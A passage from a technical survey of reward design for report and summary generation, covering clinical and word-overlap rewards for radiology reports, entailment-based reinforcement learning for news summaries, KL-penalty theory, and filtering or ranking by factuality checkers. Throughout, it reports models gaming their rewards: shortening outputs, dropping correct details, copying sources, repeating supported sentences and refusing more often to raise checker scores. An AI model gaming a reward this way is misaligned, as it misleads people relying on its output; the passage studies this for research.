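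The comparison probably favours BLEU-4. REVA-PO saves the checkpoint with the best validation score and returns to it every three epochs. That score is mostly an average of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, with RadGraph F1 given a weight of only 0.1. The method therefore tends to discard gains in RadGraph F1 that lower word overlap, and would also discard a model that had begun to write keyword strings.

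There is also direct evidence that BLEU-4 can guide a model towards correct findings. Before reward training, the researchers sampled four reports for each validation image and computed advantages from BLEU-4 and from CheXpert F1. The two advantages had the same sign for 75.6% of the reports, so BLEU-4 usually pushed a report's probability in the same direction as a clinical score would have. CheXpert F1 was a poor reward because it varied so much between samples that training collapsed early.

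### Adding word overlap to a clinical reward

Word overlap can also support a clinical reward instead of replacing it. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, presented a system called DEER, which uses the reward

$$r = F_1(\text{labels}) + \gamma\, \text{BLEU-2}.$$

The F1 compares the CheXbert labels of the output and the reference, and BLEU-2 counts matching words and word pairs. Training starts with $\gamma = 0$ and later switches to $\gamma = 0.25$. The table compares this schedule with two alternatives on MIMIC-CXR.

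| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| Label F1 only | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| Label F1 and BLEU-2 throughout | 0.481 | 0.615 | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| Label F1 first, then both | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Rewarding the labels alone raised F1 by 0.129 but cut BLEU-4 in half. Adding BLEU-2 in the later phase restored the lost overlap without lowering F1. Lu and colleagues conclude that mixing the two rewards from the start lowers accuracy, but the difference in F1 is only 0.006, too small to support this without repeated runs. Most of the gain in F1 came from recall. Precision stayed below 0.5, so the reports still contained many conditions that the references didn't mention.

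DEER also addresses a weakness of GRPO and self-critical training, which both give every word in a report the same advantage. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) argues that a single score can't give precise feedback on a report that covers several findings. Lu and colleagues multiply each word's advantage by a weight that depends on how strongly the word affects CheXbert's output for the diseases in the reference. To check the weights, they masked the 10% of words with the highest weights in 10,000 sampled reports. This changed the labels 32.7% of the time, compared with 16.4% for randomly chosen words. With the full training set, the weighting raised F1 from 0.507 to 0.516 and BLEU-4 from 0.074 to 0.125.

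With a label-based reward, GRPO often learns nothing from a group of sampled reports, because they all receive the same reward and every advantage is zero. Lu and colleagues found this in 35.5% of groups. When they favoured images for which the likelihood-trained model's diagnoses varied most between samples, the share fell to 16.9%. With this selection, training on a fifth of the data gave the same F1 as training on all of it.

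*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines several clinical rewards without any word-overlap term. Its system, ARIVE, inspects regions of the X-ray and writes out its reasoning before the report. One reward checks whether it chose the right regions, two compare CheXbert labels in the reasoning and in the report, and a fourth averages the simple, partial and complete RadGraph scores. Huang and colleagues standardise each reward within its group before averaging them, so a reward with a wide spread can't dominate. The KL weight is 0.01, as in Gundersen and colleagues' runs.

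On MIMIC-CXR, this stage raised clinical F1 from 60.1 to 65.2, RadGraph F1 from 23.6 to 27.1 and GREEN from 32.0 to 36.0. It is hard to determine how much the RadGraph reward contributed to these gains. On a second test set, limited to abnormal findings, removing the RadGraph reward lowered RadGraph F1 from 20.7 to 20.0, but removing the reward for the report's CheXbert labels raised the score to 21.2. Differences of that size may be due to chance.

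The reports that Huang and colleagues print are of normal length and read well. A radiologist who didn't know where the reports came from judged that 50% of ARIVE's reports needed at most minor edits, compared with 81% of the human references and 56% of the reports from Qwen3.5, a much larger general-purpose model that had lower automatic scores. Qwen3.5 also reported 216 observations that were missing from the references, compared with 66 for ARIVE. The radiologist could see the X-ray and may have accepted some of these observations.

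### What may explain the contrast with 2022

The best-supported explanation is that the 2022 model never trained on the RadGraph reward alone. Half of its reward weight was on BERTScore, which falls when a report leaves out much of the reference. In Gundersen and colleagues' experiments, training on BERTScore alone kept reports at their original length, and training on RadCliQ, which combines RadGraph with other scores, improved every measure. ARIVE also combined RadGraph with other rewards and improved. The version of the RadGraph reward probably matters too, since the run that failed in 2025 used the complete version, which was the weakest version in 2022.

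The remaining explanations are conjecture. One is that a KL penalty discourages early stopping less than a likelihood loss does. The likelihood loss trains on full-length references, so it grows without limit as the model becomes certain to stop early, while the KL penalty stays bounded. If the anchor model would end a report at a certain point 5% of the time, a model that always ends it there incurs a penalty of only $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$ per report. At a weight of 0.01 this is 0.03, which is tiny compared with advantages of around 1. REVA-PO used KL weights of 0.05 to 0.12, and its RadGraph run didn't collapse, but its return to earlier checkpoints may have mattered more. ARIVE shows that a weight of 0.01 isn't enough to cause collapse without a reward that favours it.

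GRPO may have made the gaming faster. It divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation, so it gives full weight to a shorter report that scores only slightly higher. Self-critical training would have made only a small change in that case. But the algorithm can't be the whole cause, since GRPO didn't produce very short reports with any of Gundersen and colleagues' other rewards.

The starting models also differed. The small 2022 network wrote reports that were too short and full of unmatched denials, so it could raise its reward considerably by writing more about what the image showed. RadVLM was larger and already well trained, so it may have had fewer easy ways to raise its reward by writing better reports. A larger model may also learn to exploit the reward sooner, but none of these experiments varied model size while training on a RadGraph reward.

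The decoding method could have exaggerated the gains that Delbrouck and colleagues reported in 2022. They generated their test reports with beam search, which looks for the most probable text and so favours stock phrases after likelihood training. Part of the 17.4-point gain may come from correcting that weakness. Beam search would also hide ungrammatical text that the model had learned to produce only occasionally.

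Two more runs would help separate these causes. One would use GRPO with the 2022 mixture of RadGraph, BERTScore and likelihood, and the other would use self-critical training on the complete RadGraph reward alone. None of these papers reports either run.

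## News summaries rewarded for being entailed by the article

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) scored each summary by whether the article entails it, instead of comparing it with a human-written reference as every reward described so far did. They also replaced the likelihood loss with a KL penalty.

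The main test was on XSum, whose reference summaries often include claims that the source doesn't support. The dataset uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference and the rest of the article as the source, so facts that appear only in the opening are missing from the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked three annotators to check the references for 500 articles. All three marked at least one word as unsupported in 76.9% of the references. Overall, 73.1% of the references added outside information, and 7.4% misrepresented something in the article.

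Four models trained on such references made unsupported statements about as often as the references did, in 73% to 79% of their summaries. More than 90% of what the models added beyond the article was false, whereas a journalist's additions are usually true. The models apparently learned to add details without having the knowledge to get them right.

Maynez and colleagues also found that a summary's probability of being entailed by the article had a rank correlation of 0.431 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1. But they warned that a model can easily raise this probability by copying from the article, so a reward based on it needs a second term that keeps the output a summary.

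### One score at the end of the summary

The checker is an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5, trained on ANLI, a set of text pairs that people wrote to fool earlier entailment models. It comes from *TRUE* (2022), which compared 12 checkers on 11 datasets and found large entailment models among the best. Pasunuru and Bansal had also tried using the article as the premise, but with a much weaker classifier, and this worked less well than using the reference summary. The stronger classifier probably made it practical to use the article instead.

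For the $n$-th word of a summary, the reward is

$$r(y_n) = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{NLI}}(y_n) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, x)}{\pi(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ is the likelihood-trained model it started from, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The entailment term $r_{\text{NLI}}$ is zero for every word except the end-of-summary marker, where it equals the log-probability that the article entails the whole summary.

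The entailment classifier scores only finished summaries because it learned from complete, grammatical texts. It can't meaningfully score a fragment such as "Two people have been arrested on", and the next few words could make that sentence true or false. As in self-critical training, a single score doesn't show which word was wrong. Roit and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the final reward from the words written so far, and used this prediction as the baseline instead of the greedy output's score. Training compares the final reward with the prediction made just before each word, so a word that follows an obvious error receives little of the penalty.

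The KL term applies to every word. If the anchor model gives a word a probability of 0.3 and the new model gives it 0.6, the term is $\log(0.3/0.6) = -0.69$. Roit and colleagues found training more stable when they applied the sum of these terms once per summary.

### The model that would earn the highest reward

We can work out exactly which model this reward favours. Write $a(y)$ for the anchor model's probability of a whole summary $y$, $e(y)$ for its entailment probability, and $\pi(y)$ for the new model's probability. The average reward is

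$$J = \sum_y \pi(y)\big[(1-\alpha)\log e(y) + \alpha \log a(y) - \alpha \log \pi(y)\big].$$

Taking $\alpha$ outside the sum and setting $k = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$ gives

$$J = \alpha \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{a(y)\, e(y)^k}{\pi(y)}.$$

Let $Z$ be the sum of $a(y)\,e(y)^k$ over all summaries, and let $\pi^*(y) = a(y)\,e(y)^k / Z$, which is a proper probability distribution. Then

$$J = \alpha \log Z - \alpha \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

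The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies the anchor probability by the entailment probability raised to the power $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. The exponent is 4 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 9 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

Suppose the anchor model chooses between two summaries. It gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, while the classifier gives them entailment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, respectively.

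| | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor model | 80% | 20% |
| Best model at α = 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Best model at α = 0.2 | 28% | 72% |
| Best model at α = 0.1 | 2% | 98% |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, the products are $0.8 \times 0.5^4 = 0.050$ and $0.2 \times 0.9^4 = 0.131$, and the second is 72% of their sum.

This is a special case of a general result. For any reward $r$ and KL weight $\beta$, the best model's probabilities are proportional to the anchor probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a similar derivation, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as updating the anchor model on evidence. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the exponent is 1, and the best model is the anchor model's distribution given that the label is "entailed". One could get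 the same distribution by sampling from the anchor model and keeping each summary with probability $e(y)$. With an exponent of 4, one would keep each summary with probability $e(y)^4$.

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit and all the probability moves to the summaries with the highest entailment probability. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward.

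Because the reward is a logarithm, a very low entailment probability sharply reduces a summary's weight. At $\alpha = 0.2$, lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.01 divides the weight by $90^4$, or about 66 million. If the reward were the plain probability, the same change at the same $\alpha$ would divide the weight by only $e^{4 \times 0.89} \approx 35$.

### Entailment rates and human ratings

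The table shows results for the 11-billion-parameter summariser on XSum. The entailment rate is the share of summaries that the reward's own classifier gives an entailment probability above 0.5. Q² is an independent checker that generates questions from a summary and compares the summary's answers with the article's.

| Training | Entailment rate | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
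| Likelihood only | 63.9 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 54.8 | 41.8 | 17.7 |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, the entailment rate rose by 19 points and ROUGE-1 fell by half a point. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the entailment rate rose by a further 11 points, but ROUGE-1 fell by another 3 and the summaries became noticeably shorter. Some of the drop in ROUGE-1 doesn't make the summaries worse for readers, because the references contain many details that aren't in the article, and a model that stops guessing at them also loses the few matches it got by luck.

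Roit and colleagues then took 100 test articles and had three raters answer four yes-or-no questions about each summary. Raters had to answer "no" if they found even a slight fault. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Summaries | Comprehensible | Supported by the article | Captures the main idea | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 99.0 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 98.0 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
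| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 98.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
| XSum references | 99.3 | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

The reward doubled the share of fully supported summaries without making them harder to understand. The reference summaries had the lowest share, 23.6%, almost the same as the 23.1% that Maynez and colleagues found with different annotators.

The published margins of error, about ±5 points, are calculated as if all 300 ratings were independent, although each summary received three ratings. If each summary counted only once, the 29-point gain at $\alpha = 0.1$ would still be more than four standard errors. The 12-point gain at $\alpha = 0.2$ would be slightly less than two, so it is less certain.

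These ratings also help show whether the gain is real or comes from exploiting the classifier's mistakes, which the earlier experiments left open. Going from likelihood training to $\alpha = 0.1$ raised the entailment rate by 30.7 points and the human rating by 29.3. If the model had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, the human rating would have risen much less.

The two measures still differ greatly in level, at 94.7% and 56.6%. By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries at $\alpha = 0.1$ were not fully supported. In 28 of these, the error was a local addition, usually a name, number, place or job title that the article doesn't mention. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, but the article gives him no title. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relies on facts it learned in training as well as on the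 article, which would explain why it accepts a title missing from the article. More training on the same reward can't remove errors that the classifier doesn't detect.

The ratings for main idea and conciseness call for some caution. Under the rating guidelines, a contradiction in key details could make the main idea unrecoverable, so better support from the article can by itself raise the main idea rating. Also, none of the four questions penalizes a summary for omitting a useful secondary detail, so a shorter summary could do well on all four while giving the reader less information.

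### The sweep over α and temperature

The two reward-trained models differ in both $\alpha$ and sampling temperature. The model with $\alpha = 0.2$ used a temperature of 0.3, and the model with $\alpha = 0.1$ used 1. Sampling divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely words. For example, three words with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1 would have probabilities of about 0.91, 0.09 and 0.002 at 0.3.

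Roit and colleagues chose these settings from a grid of 24 runs, which combined eight values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8 with temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. As $\alpha$ rises over this range, the exponent in the formula for the best model falls from 9 to 0.25. As the formula predicts, a smaller $\alpha$ gave higher entailment rates and lower ROUGE. It also gave shorter summaries that took more of their words from the article.

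At a fixed $\alpha$, a higher temperature also raised the entailment rate and lowered ROUGE, probably because the more varied samples included summaries that the anchor model was unlikely to produce. At a low temperature, the model rarely generates a summary like the second one in the example above, so training has little chance to reinforce such summaries, even though they score well. Low temperatures also kept summaries closer to the average length in the data.

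Between the two published models, the penalty weakens and exploration widens, and both changes therefore move the results in the same direction. Their combined effect is a drop in summary length from 20.1 to 17.7 words and a rise in human-rated support from 39.0% to 56.6%.

### Why summaries lose details

With a perfect classifier, removing a detail from a summary can never lower the entailment score. For example, an article that entails "Two people have been arrested after a boy died at a water park" also entails "Two people have been arrested". Only the KL term encourages the model to keep such details, because the anchor model learned from references that contain them.

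Suppose adding a detail multiplies a summary's entailment probability by $p$. Under the formula for the best model, the version with the detail is then more probable than the version without it only if the anchor model makes it more than $(1/p)^k$ times as probable.

| Probability that the detail is supported | Odds needed at α = 0.2 | Odds needed at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
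| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 512 to 1 |

A doubtful detail almost always disappears, as it should. But at $\alpha = 0.1$, if the anchor model includes a detail only twice as often as it omits it, the best model would usually omit that detail even when it is 90% likely to be right.

Roit and colleagues tracked how the model trained with $\alpha = 0.2$ summarized 200 articles over the course of training. They compared versions 4,000 steps apart and picked 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed, mostly from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 cases, the summary had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a cause. One summary, about two arrests, lost the words "on suspicion of manslaughter". In 13 cases, the model had replaced something specific with something broader, so that two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". In 16 it changed the claim itself, and in 8 it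 replaced one participant or detail with another. Some cases belong to more than one group.

So up to two-thirds of the changes made a summary vaguer or less complete rather than correcting it. Losing a detail improves a summary when the detail was false, and the conciseness ratings suggest that readers didn't miss most of the lost details. The study doesn't report how many of them were correct.

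Copying from the article, another easy way to raise an entailment reward, played little part here. The share of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0% at $\alpha = 0.1$. Density, which measures roughly how long the copied stretches are, rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, so the model was reusing single words rather than whole phrases. It copied little because XSum references are almost never sentences from the article, so the anchor model gives such sentences tiny probabilities. If the anchor model gives a copied sentence a millionth of the probability of its usual summary, the entailment probability would have to be $10^{6/9} \approx 4.6$ times higher to compensate at $\alpha = 0.1$, and about 32 times higher at $\alpha = 0.2$. A 32-fold increase is possible only if the usual summary's entailment probability is below about 0.03.

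Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of words copied in long stretches rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the share of expected short answers that appeared in the model's output fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

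With a KL penalty, copying stayed at 39.2%, but answers still shrank to 60 words. Sentences that needed no evidence beyond the question became more common, and refusals to answer rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. The penalty helped, but the reward still favoured answers that claimed less. Question answering differs from summarising news, and the anchor model already copied a lot, but Roit and colleagues observed the same pressure towards omission.

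### Why small models shortened their summaries more

Roit and colleagues repeated the training at $\alpha = 0.2$ with summarisers of three sizes. Entailment rates rose for all three. Summary length changed only slightly for the models with 11 billion and 770 million parameters, but the summaries from the 220-million-parameter model ended up half as long as the references.

They suggest that a larger anchor model gives lower probabilities to uninformative summaries, and the formula supports this. Suppose a half-length summary has an entailment probability of 0.95 and the full one has 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the short version gains a factor of $(0.95/0.5)^4 \approx 13$. That is enough to favor the short version if the anchor model gives it a tenth of the full summary's probability, but not if it gives it a hundredth. The larger models may also have been better at finding summaries that satisfied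 both terms.

Size alone may not determine whether a model collapses. The published test results include another 220-million-parameter model, trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a temperature of 0.3, whose summaries averaged 17.7 words and whose entailment rate rose from 52.4% to 79.9%. However, that model may be a checkpoint from before any collapse.

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had a similar problem when they used a checker's score directly as the reward. Models often lost their earlier abilities unless both the summariser and the checker were large. They instead paired similar summaries of the same article, kept only the pairs that two checkers that need little compute ranked the same way, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked summary. On XSum, this raised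 the AlignScore (a separate checker's score) of BART, a summariser with 406 million parameters, from 61.9 to 86.6, while ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 33.9.

This training was stable, but it produced summaries with fewer details. When ChatGPT compared the overall quality of summaries from before and after the training, its choices were almost evenly split for BART. For three larger models, it chose the summaries from before the training 56% to 61% of the time, often because they were more detailed.

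The same experiments hint at how much harm XSum's references do. LLaMA-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues had not trained on those references, started with an AlignScore of 86.1, about what BART reached only after the extra training. LLaMA-3.2 is also larger and newer than BART, so the references can't account for the whole difference.

### The same classifier without a reward

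The classifier can also influence training without reinforcement learning. Roit and colleagues tried two such methods on the 11-billion-parameter model. The first removed every training example whose reference the classifier rejected, which left 60% of the data. The second kept all the data but put a phrase, known as a control code, before each article to indicate whether its reference was entailed. At test time, every article got the control code for "entailed".

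| Training | Entailment rate | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Supported, by human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 63.9 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 27.3 |
| Filtered references | 74.5 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| Control code | 71.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 | not rated |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 39.0 |

The entailment reward at $\alpha = 0.2$ gave a much higher entailment rate than either likelihood training or filtering, and its ROUGE-1 score fell between theirs. Filtering scored four points higher than likelihood training on human-rated support, which is well within the margin of error.

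One reason may be that the filter let through so many bad references. The classifier accepted 60% of them, but human raters found only about 24% fully supported. If the same rates hold throughout the training data, at least three-fifths of the references that passed the filter still contained something unsupported. The reward used the same lenient classifier to score the model's own summaries, so the model got a lower score whenever it invented something the classifier could detect. Filtering removes some bad examples but doesn't correct the model's own mistakes.

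### Entailment compared with human preferences

Another way to avoid relying on references is to ask people which summaries they prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected nearly 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model to predict which summary people preferred. They then trained a summariser on that reward, again with one score for the whole summary and a KL penalty. They used the penalty to stop the summariser from settling on a single kind of output, and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason also applies to an entailment classifier, which may be unreliable on unusual text.

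Roit and colleagues trained their own model on the same Reddit posts with $\alpha = 0.1$ and compared its summaries with those Stiennon and colleagues released. They also tested both models on CNN/Daily Mail, which neither model had been trained on.

| Test set | Training | Entailment rate | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Likelihood only | 94.1 | 74.3 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
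| Reddit | Entailment reward | 99.4 | 77.6 | 36.6 | 26.6 |
| Reddit | Human preferences | 94.6 | 74.2 | 33.7 | 37.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Likelihood only | 92.5 | 69.5 | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Entailment reward | 95.0 | 71.1 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Human preferences | 91.5 | 70.4 | 32.5 | 32.7 |

On the Reddit posts, the entailment reward raised consistency with hardly any change in ROUGE or length. Likelihood training alone had already reached 94.1% consistency on these posts, compared with 63.9% on XSum, so there were far fewer inconsistent summaries to correct.

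The model trained on human preferences wrote summaries 40% longer than those of the model trained with the entailment reward. Longer summaries have more chances to contain an error, but this explains only part of the difference in their entailment rates. If errors were equally likely at every word, cutting the preference-trained model's summaries from 37.1 to 26.6 words would raise its entailment rate from 94.6% to about 96%, still below the other model's 99.4%.

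The comparison also favours the entailment reward because the entailment rate comes from the same classifier that supplied the reward. On the independent Q² score, the model trained with that reward leads by only 3.4 points on Reddit and 0.7 on CNN/Daily Mail. The preference-trained summariser has 6.7 billion parameters and a different architecture, so the table can't isolate the effect of the reward.

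The two rewards also measure different things. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers rated the reward-trained model's summaries above those from likelihood training for accuracy, coherence, overall quality and especially coverage of the post. After a correction for length, they still preferred these summaries to the human references about 65% of the time. An entailment reward does not measure coverage. No readers compared the two models' summaries directly, so it is unknown whether readers would accept less coverage for a lower risk of error.

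## Summaries trained by filtering data or ranking candidates with a factuality score

Developers can use a factuality score in training without a policy gradient. They can use it to choose which references the model imitates, or to rank candidate summaries and train the model to give the higher-ranked ones higher probabilities. Ordinary gradients are enough in both cases because the score is used only to select or rank existing texts.

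### Filtering references by their entities

Roit and colleagues' filtered baseline needed an 11-billion-parameter classifier to decide which references to discard. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used a much cheaper test. If a summary $h$ contains $N(h)$ named entities, and $N(h \cap s)$ of them have a match in the source $s$, its source precision is

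$$\text{prec}_s = \frac{N(h \cap s)}{N(h)}.$$

An entity matches if any part of it, other than a stop word such as "the", occurs in the article. Matching ignores capitalization, and the filter skips dates, times and numbers because their wording varies too much. The filter deletes every reference sentence that contains an unmatched entity and drops the article-summary pair if no sentence remains.

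Suppose an article reports that Leeds is closing three libraries and quotes "Councillor Patel". The reference summary reads "Libraries in Leeds, West Yorkshire, are to close, says Anita Patel". "Leeds" matches, and "Anita Patel" matches by surname, but "West Yorkshire" doesn't appear in the article, so precision is 2/3 and the filter drops the pair. Leeds is in West Yorkshire, but dropping the pair is still reasonable because most of what Maynez and colleagues' models added to XSum articles was false.

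The test is lenient in other ways. A wrong first name would pass, because "Patel" alone is enough for a match. If the article mentioned a road "west of the city", the word "west" would match "West Yorkshire". A summary in which Patel opposes closures she actually proposed has perfect precision.

In XSum's test set, 79.3% of the references' entities occur in the article, compared with 96.6% for CNN/Daily Mail. The filter removed 34% of XSum's training pairs and only 0.1% of CNN/Daily Mail's. On XSum, it raised the source precision of BART's summaries (the share of their entities that occur in the article) from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 45.6 to 45.4. The summaries covered 79.6% of the references' entities, down from 80.3%, so the model didn't raise precision by omitting many names.

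Filtering sometimes made the summaries vaguer. Before filtering, one summary compared coffee drinking in Italy and the Netherlands with the UK, which the article never mentions. After filtering, the summary said that the desire for coffee may be in our DNA and named no country. Nan and colleagues didn't have people rate the summaries for consistency, so the effect on errors other than invented names is unknown.

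### How a ranking loss works

A ranking loss compares texts that the model wrote, so unlike filtering it can act directly on the model's errors. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) scored candidates with ROUGE and developed the version of the loss that later factuality work adopted. They found that BART gave the best candidate in a set a higher probability than the worst only 54.8% of the time.

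For each article, the model generates several candidates, and a checker orders them from best, $S_1$, to worst, $S_n$. Each candidate has a length-normalised log-probability

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|S|^{\alpha}} \sum_{t} \log p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, x).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the average per token. Without the division, long summaries would usually lose, because every token adds a negative number to the sum. The contrastive loss penalises the model when a worse candidate has too high an $f$:

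$$L_{\text{ctr}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big), \qquad L = L_{\text{MLE}} + \gamma L_{\text{ctr}}.$$

$L_{\text{MLE}}$ is the likelihood loss, and $\lambda$ sets the margin by which the better candidate has to win.

Suppose the checker scores candidate A above candidate B. A has 10 tokens and a total log-probability of −6.0, while B has 12 tokens and a total of −4.8. Dividing by length gives $f(A) = -0.60$ and $f(B) = -0.40$, so the model gives a higher score to the summary with the lower factuality score. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is −0.40 + 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.30. Training raises $f(A)$ and lowers $f(B)$. For example, once they reach −0.45 and −0.55, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

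The loss depends only on the order of the candidates. Checker scores of 0.51 and 0.50 produce the same loss as 0.90 and 0.10, so a near tie counts as much as a blatant error. The loss also falls if both candidates become less probable, as long as B falls further, and it doesn't control where the lost probability goes. This is one reason to keep the likelihood loss. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on CNN/Daily Mail, a model trained on the contrastive loss alone could still rank summaries but could no longer generate them. When they combined the two losses, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 with a contrastive weight of $\gamma = 0$ to 47.78 at $\gamma = 100$, then fell to 46.83 at $\gamma = 1000$.

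### Ranking by factuality instead of ROUGE

*Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning* (Chern, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps this loss and $\gamma = 100$ but changes the score. One of its checkers, BARTScore, is the log-likelihood that a BART model assigns to the summary given the article. The other, DAE, estimates whether the article supports each of the summary's dependency arcs, which are grammatical links between pairs of words such as a verb and its subject. The least supported arc determines the score.

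They trained BART on 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles and PEGASUS, a similar summariser, on 1,000 from XSum. An expert then read summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail and 200 XSum articles, judged whether the article supported everything in each summary, and rated the summary's coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Ranked by | ROUGE-1 | Fully supported | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
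| CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE | 45.75 | 76% | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 41.07 | 99% | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DAE | 42.20 | 99% | 4.03 | 4.04 |
| XSum | ROUGE | 47.28 | 38% | 3.52 | 3.25 |
| XSum | BARTScore | 41.85 | 51% | 3.73 | 3.50 |
| XSum | DAE | 44.38 | 50% | 3.62 | 3.29 |

The gains are large for so little data, and the margin may be part of the reason. Chern and colleagues set the margin $\lambda$ to 1, reasoning that $\gamma$ already controls the size of the loss. But $\gamma$ doesn't affect when the loss reaches zero. With $\alpha = 1$ and a margin of 1, that happens only when the better candidate is at least $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable per token as the next one, so training would almost never stop pushing the candidates apart.

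The baseline also makes the method look better, because ranking by ROUGE can make summaries less consistent. In *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models*, Zablotskaia, Khalman and colleagues (2023) measured entailment rates on XSum of 54.0% for PEGASUS and 49.8% for BRIO, which is PEGASUS after ROUGE ranking. On CNN/Daily Mail, their raters found that 98% of summaries from an ordinary likelihood-trained model were fully supported. The 76% in the table looks low by comparison, though the raters and models differ. Some of the rise to 99% may only undo the effect of the ROUGE ranking.

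### Calibrating with entailment scores

Zablotskaia and colleagues ranked candidates with the same kind of checker as Roit and colleagues. For a pair in which $y_+$ has the higher entailment score, their loss is

$$L_{\text{cal}} = \max\big(0,\; \beta - \log p(y_+ \mid x) + \log p(y_- \mid x)\big),$$

plus a KL penalty. They varied $\beta$ to control how strongly training changed the model. The table shows the results for a T5-Large summariser on XSum's validation articles, where "copied" is the share of summary tokens that also occur in the article.

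| Calibration | Entailment rate | ROUGE-1 | Copied | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 44.7 | 73.4 | 16.9 |
| Mild | 57.2 | 44.8 | 74.1 | 17.2 |
| Strong | 77.5 | 41.3 | 80.9 | 17.3 |
| Strongest | 81.2 | 39.5 | 83.0 | 18.1 |

Raters found 85% of the calibrated model's XSum summaries fully supported, compared with 67% of the uncalibrated model's, and average quality rose from 2.96 to 3.43 out of 5. The difference in support is about three standard errors for samples of 100. On four other datasets, where the uncalibrated models already scored 88% or more, the share of supported summaries changed by between −3 and +5 points, which could easily be chance.

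Filtering data or ranking candidates with an entailment score often made summaries longer, whereas using entailment as a reward in reinforcement learning made them shorter. On SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues, the average length grew from 18.9 to 29.1, and on forum discussions the share of repeated tokens tripled to 19.1%. The checker doesn't penalise repetition, because repeating a supported sentence leaves the summary supported. Zablotskaia and colleagues describe this behaviour as a form of cheating.

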